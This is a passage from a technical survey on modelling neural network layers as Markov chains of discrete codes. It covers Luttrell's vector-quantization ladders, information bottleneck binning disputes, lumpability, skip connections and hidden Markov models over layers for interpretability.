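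L = (average of ‖x − m(y)‖²) / 2s² + average cost of naming the code + a constant

The constant depends on V, s and d, but not on the codes. Minimising L therefore means balancing the quantization error against the average number of bits needed to specify a code, which is at least the entropy of the code frequencies. Using more codes reduces the error but usually increases the number of bits.

Take four equally likely inputs: −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1. With one code at 0, the average squared error is 1.01 and naming the code costs nothing. With two codes, at −1 and 1, the error is 0.01 and the name costs ln 2, or 0.693 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With four codes, the error is zero and the name costs 1.386 nats. Leaving out the constant, the totals are:

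| Noise scale s | One code | Two codes | Four codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.505** | 0.698 | 1.386 |
| 0.5 | 2.020 | **0.713** | 1.386 |
| 0.05 | 202.0 | 2.693 | **1.386** |

The total is 0.01/(2s²) + 0.693 with two codes and 1.01/(2s²) with one, so two codes give a lower total when s is below about 0.85. Four codes give a lower total than two when s is below about 0.085. Totals are comparable only within the same row, because the constant changes with s.

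The theory therefore doesn't determine the right number of codes, which was also the hardest setting to choose in k-means. Instead, we have to decide how much detail matters. Luttrell's derivation treats s as fixed, and learning it from the data wouldn't settle this. Four codes reproduce the four inputs perfectly, so making s smaller would keep lowering their total cost, including the constant, until s was about as small as the cell V.

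Counting the bits needed to name a code also changes which code an input should get. Suppose the model gives the codes at −1 and 1 probabilities of 90% and 10%, and s is 0.5. The boundary between them moves from 0 to about 0.27, so an input of 0.2 gets the code at −1 even though it is closer to 1. Luttrell's 1997 report usually leaves out these bits, so each input gets the nearest code.

### More layers and Kohonen maps

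With more layers, Luttrell makes the same Gaussian assumption for every pair of neighbouring layers, and the objective becomes a sum:

L = Σₗ (average squared error in rebuilding layer l from layer l + 1) / 2sₗ² + cost of naming the top code + a constant

Luttrell calls this a VQ-ladder. Only the top code needs a name, so the length of that name matters less as the ladder grows. Each quantizer's output is the next one's input, so the quantizers are not independent.

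Vector quantizers measure distances between vectors, but the numbers that identify codes are arbitrary, so code 3 may have nothing in common with code 4. A quantizer that merges the two because their numbers are close could lose a lot of information.

A Kohonen map avoids this by placing its codes on a line or grid. Whenever it adjusts one code during training, it also adjusts that code's neighbours, so neighbouring codes come to represent similar inputs. Luttrell derives an approximate version of this rule from a chain with an input x, a code y and a coarser code z. Since z doesn't fully determine y, decoding z may give a different code, y′, with probability

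Pr(y′ | y) = Σ_z Pr(y′ | z) Pr(z | y)

Luttrell calls this effect probability leakage. To keep the reconstruction accurate, the codes that the upper layer confuses need to have similar vectors.

For example, suppose the upper layer merges code 1 with code 2 and code 3 with code 4, and decoding then picks either member of a pair with equal probability. If the four codes stand for 0, 1, 10 and 11, in that order, an input of 0 has an average squared error of 0.5. If they stand for 0, 10, 1 and 11, its error is 50. Minimising the error therefore puts similar codes next to each other, and the leakage probabilities act like Kohonen's neighbourhoods. The match is only approximate, because Kohonen's method picks the code nearest to the input, while Luttrell's picks the one with the lowest expected error after leakage.

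Using one code per input is also a severe limit, because the codebook must grow exponentially with the number of dimensions to keep the same precision along each one. The 1999 paper therefore draws several codes at random for each input and averages their vectors. Suppose each input is a point on a torus, specified by two angles. With few draws, each code covers a small patch, limited in both angles. With more draws, the codes can split into two groups, one per angle, where each code covers a range of that angle alone. Eight codes, four for each angle, can then distinguish 16 patches.

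Codes for separate angles would be easier to interpret than codes for combinations, but they appear only with some settings. With more than about 12 codes, patches are always the better solution for the torus. *Using Self-Organising Mappings to Learn the Structure of Data Manifolds* (2004), also by Luttrell, links several such encoders in a chain. Trained on data with correlations at several levels, the chain first split the data into separate channels and then gradually merged the correlated ones.

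### What later autoencoders share with the theory

The VQ-VAE has much the same objective as Luttrell's two-layer network, which is to minimize a squared reconstruction error plus the information needed to specify a discrete code. Van den Oord and colleagues give all K codes equal probability during training, so the second term is always log K and has no effect. The VQ-VAE's encoder can also assign the same code to inputs that are far apart in the original space.

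Hierarchical quantized autoencoders are closer to the ladder. They stack several quantized autoencoders, each encoding the output of the one below, so the codes form a Markov chain from level to level.

All these methods train a new network, whereas an interpretability researcher starts with one that is already trained. Training improves the upward pass in Luttrell's theory, but in a frozen network the upward pass is fixed and the researcher wants to explain it. One could adapt the theory by assigning codes to each layer's activations, fitting only the downward model, and counting the bits needed to describe each layer's code given the code above it. A low count would show that the codes in neighbouring layers are closely related, but not that the network uses them. The count would also be higher than necessary if the codes didn't form a Markov chain.

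### Why codes may not form a chain

Suppose four equally likely inputs, numbered 1 to 4, pass through three layers unchanged. Each layer has its own codebook:

| Input | Code in layer 1 | Code in layer 2 | Code in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | D |
| 2 | A | C | D |
| 3 | B | C | E |
| 4 | B | C | E |

The activations form a Markov chain because each one fully determines the next, but the codes do not form one. When the middle layer's code is C, the last layer's code is equally likely to be D or E, and knowing whether the first layer's code was A or B determines which it is. The middle layer's activation still distinguishes A from B, but its code is C in both cases.

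A larger codebook helps only if its codes keep the distinctions that later codes depend on. If the middle layer had one code for inputs 1 and 3 and another for 2 and 4, it would carry a full bit of information about the input, but the last code could still be predicted only 50% of the time.

A grouping of a Markov chain's states is lumpable if all the states in each group have the same probability of moving to each of the next groups. The groups then form a Markov chain themselves, whatever the distribution of inputs. In the example, group C fails this condition because inputs 1 and 2 always lead to D while 3 and 4 always lead to E.

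This condition is very strict for a network without randomness, because all activations with the same code must lead to the same code in the next layer. The first code would then determine all the others. Codes that don't meet the condition can still form a Markov chain, but only for particular distributions of inputs, so the property might disappear on a different kind of text.

Researchers can test for the problem, as with codes over time, by checking whether adding the code from two layers below improves the prediction of a layer's code. Aligning the codebooks can help. In the example, the problem would be solved if the middle layer also used the grouping {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

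### The effect of skip connections

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, as in a transformer's residual stream. The example above is an extreme case in which the layers add nothing. Skip connections make such failures more likely because a detail that one layer's code leaves out can remain in the stream and reappear in a later layer's code.

The full activations can form a Markov chain even with skip connections, because each state of the residual stream is the previous state plus something computed from it. The layers' contributions alone may not form one. Suppose the stream starts at either 3 or 5, the first layer adds 1, and the second doubles the total by adding 4 or 6. The second layer's contribution depends on the starting value, which can't be determined from the first layer's contribution because that is 1 in both cases. There was therefore no reason to expect a Markov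 chain in the GPT-2 experiment that coded each component's contribution separately.

A single token's residual stream also doesn't form a Markov chain across a transformer's layers, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The state would have to include the residual streams of those tokens too.

*Mutual information estimation for graph convolutional neural networks* (2022) describes a similar problem in networks that process graphs. Every layer of such a network also uses the connections between the graph's nodes, which are part of the input, so one layer's output alone doesn't determine the next layer's output.

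### Measuring information by binning

The largest body of research that treats layers as a Markov chain comes from information bottleneck theory. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that a good network should keep the information it needs to predict the label and discard the rest. By the data processing inequality, no layer in a Markov chain can have more information about the input or the label than the layer before it.

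Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured both kinds of information during training. Their networks had up to seven hidden layers and learned a yes-or-no rule about 12 binary inputs, which have 4,096 possible patterns. The neurons used tanh, a function whose output lies between −1 and 1. To estimate the information, they divided each neuron's output range into 30 equal bins and treated the combination of bins across a layer's neurons as the layer's state.

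These states are discrete codes from a fixed grid, like the cells that Omlin and Giles used to extract automata. A layer of three neurons has 30³ = 27,000 possible codes. Since the network has no randomness, the measured information about the input equals the entropy of the codes, which is at most 12 bits for 4,096 equally likely patterns.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that during training, the layers gained information about the label in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase. They attributed the compression to the randomness of gradient descent on small batches, and believed that compression was largely why the networks could avoid overfitting.

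In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) argued that this account does not hold in general and that the phases mainly reflect the choice of tanh. As training increases the weights, many tanh outputs move close to −1 or 1 and end up in the same few bins. For example, 0.96 and 0.99 share a bin when there are 30 bins but not when there are 256, though the values remain distinct in the network itself. They found no compression phase with ReLU, which has no upper limit.

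Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics had estimated the information incorrectly and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators and still didn't find the two phases.

Binning has such a large effect because the exact answer is usually uninformative. Geiger (2020) explains in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that a typical network without randomness gives every input in a dataset a different activation. Every layer therefore keeps all the information about which input it was given. If the inputs are continuous, that information is usually infinite. A lower figure comes from the bins or another choice the researcher made.

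Of the 20 lines of work in Geiger's review, six found compression, five didn't, and nine had mixed results. Geiger concludes that the measurements often show geometric compression, where activations shrink together or form tight clusters. The evidence against a causal link between compression and good performance on new data was stronger than the evidence for one.

Geiger also notes that the layers of a feed-forward network form a Markov chain, but their binned versions don't necessarily. Measurements based on the bins can therefore violate the data processing inequality even though the network itself satisfies it. One study in the review used a network with two neurons in its third hidden layer and 12 in its fourth. Throughout training, the fourth layer seemed to have more information about the input than the third, because 12 neurons have many more possible combinations of bins than two.

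Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, removed the measurement problem by changing the network. They trained networks whose neurons could take only 256 values each, so that the discrete states were the ones the network computed with. This is the same step that Tamkin and colleagues took with codebooks, and it guarantees that the discrete states of these feed-forward networks form a Markov chain. On Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task, averaged over 50 runs, the results were:

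| | Compression with tanh | Compression with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | Yes | Yes |
| Last hidden layer | Yes | No |
| Earlier hidden layers | No | No |

Compression can therefore be real, but it isn't a general feature of training. Lorenzen and colleagues also repeated the original measurements on ordinary networks, using different numbers of bins. With 30 bins, the measured information about the label sometimes rose from one layer to the next in the ReLU network, which violates the data processing inequality.

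Their exact method has limits too. On handwritten digits, it gave informative results for a network that narrowed to two neurons, but that network was only about 90% accurate. Wider networks were over 95% accurate, but all their layers except the last kept essentially all the information about the input, even with 256 values per neuron, so measuring information exactly can't distinguish between those layers.

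The dispute has continued. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) calls many earlier analyses unreliable even on whether a compression phase exists, and studies networks with binary activations to keep the information finite. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a study of the image classifier VGG16 that found both phases. In that study, the data processing inequality held for all but one layer.

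The geometric interpretation may be more useful for research on codes. If a layer's binned entropy falls during training while the bins stay fixed, its activations are moving into fewer cells, and a small codebook may describe them well. But the fall in entropy doesn't show whether distances within a cell affect the next layer.

### Hidden Markov models over layers

A hidden Markov model can handle codes that don't form a Markov chain, because its hidden states can carry information that a layer's code leaves out. In the four-input example, two hidden states are enough. One produces the codes A, C and D, the other produces B, C and E, and the model never switches between them. The middle code is C in both cases, but the hidden state still indicates which half of the inputs the example came from.

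Unlike an HMM that runs over time, such a model would need a separate table of output probabilities for each layer if each layer has its own codebook, and usually a separate transition table too. For 12 layers with 400 codes each and 20 hidden states, that comes to about 100,000 probabilities. Each token provides only 12 codes, but a researcher can easily record millions of tokens.

There appears to be no published study that fits an HMM across the layers of a trained network. The closest work applies HMMs to how networks change over time:

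- *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) computes summary measures of a network's weights at successive points in training, and uses an HMM to divide the training into stages.
- *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) fits an HMM to the weights of networks trained on successive periods of data, to detect when the data changed. The model can only stay in its current state or move to the next one.
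- *Hidden Markov Neural Networks* (2020) treats the weights themselves as the hidden chain.

An HMM over layers would first need to predict held-out codes better than a Markov chain does. Better prediction alone wouldn't show that the hidden states exist in the network, but researchers could check for them with the kind of probing and editing that Balcells and colleagues used for belief states. In a transformer, the hidden state would also have to account for information that arrives from other tokens, which an HMM fitted to one token's codes can only treat as random.
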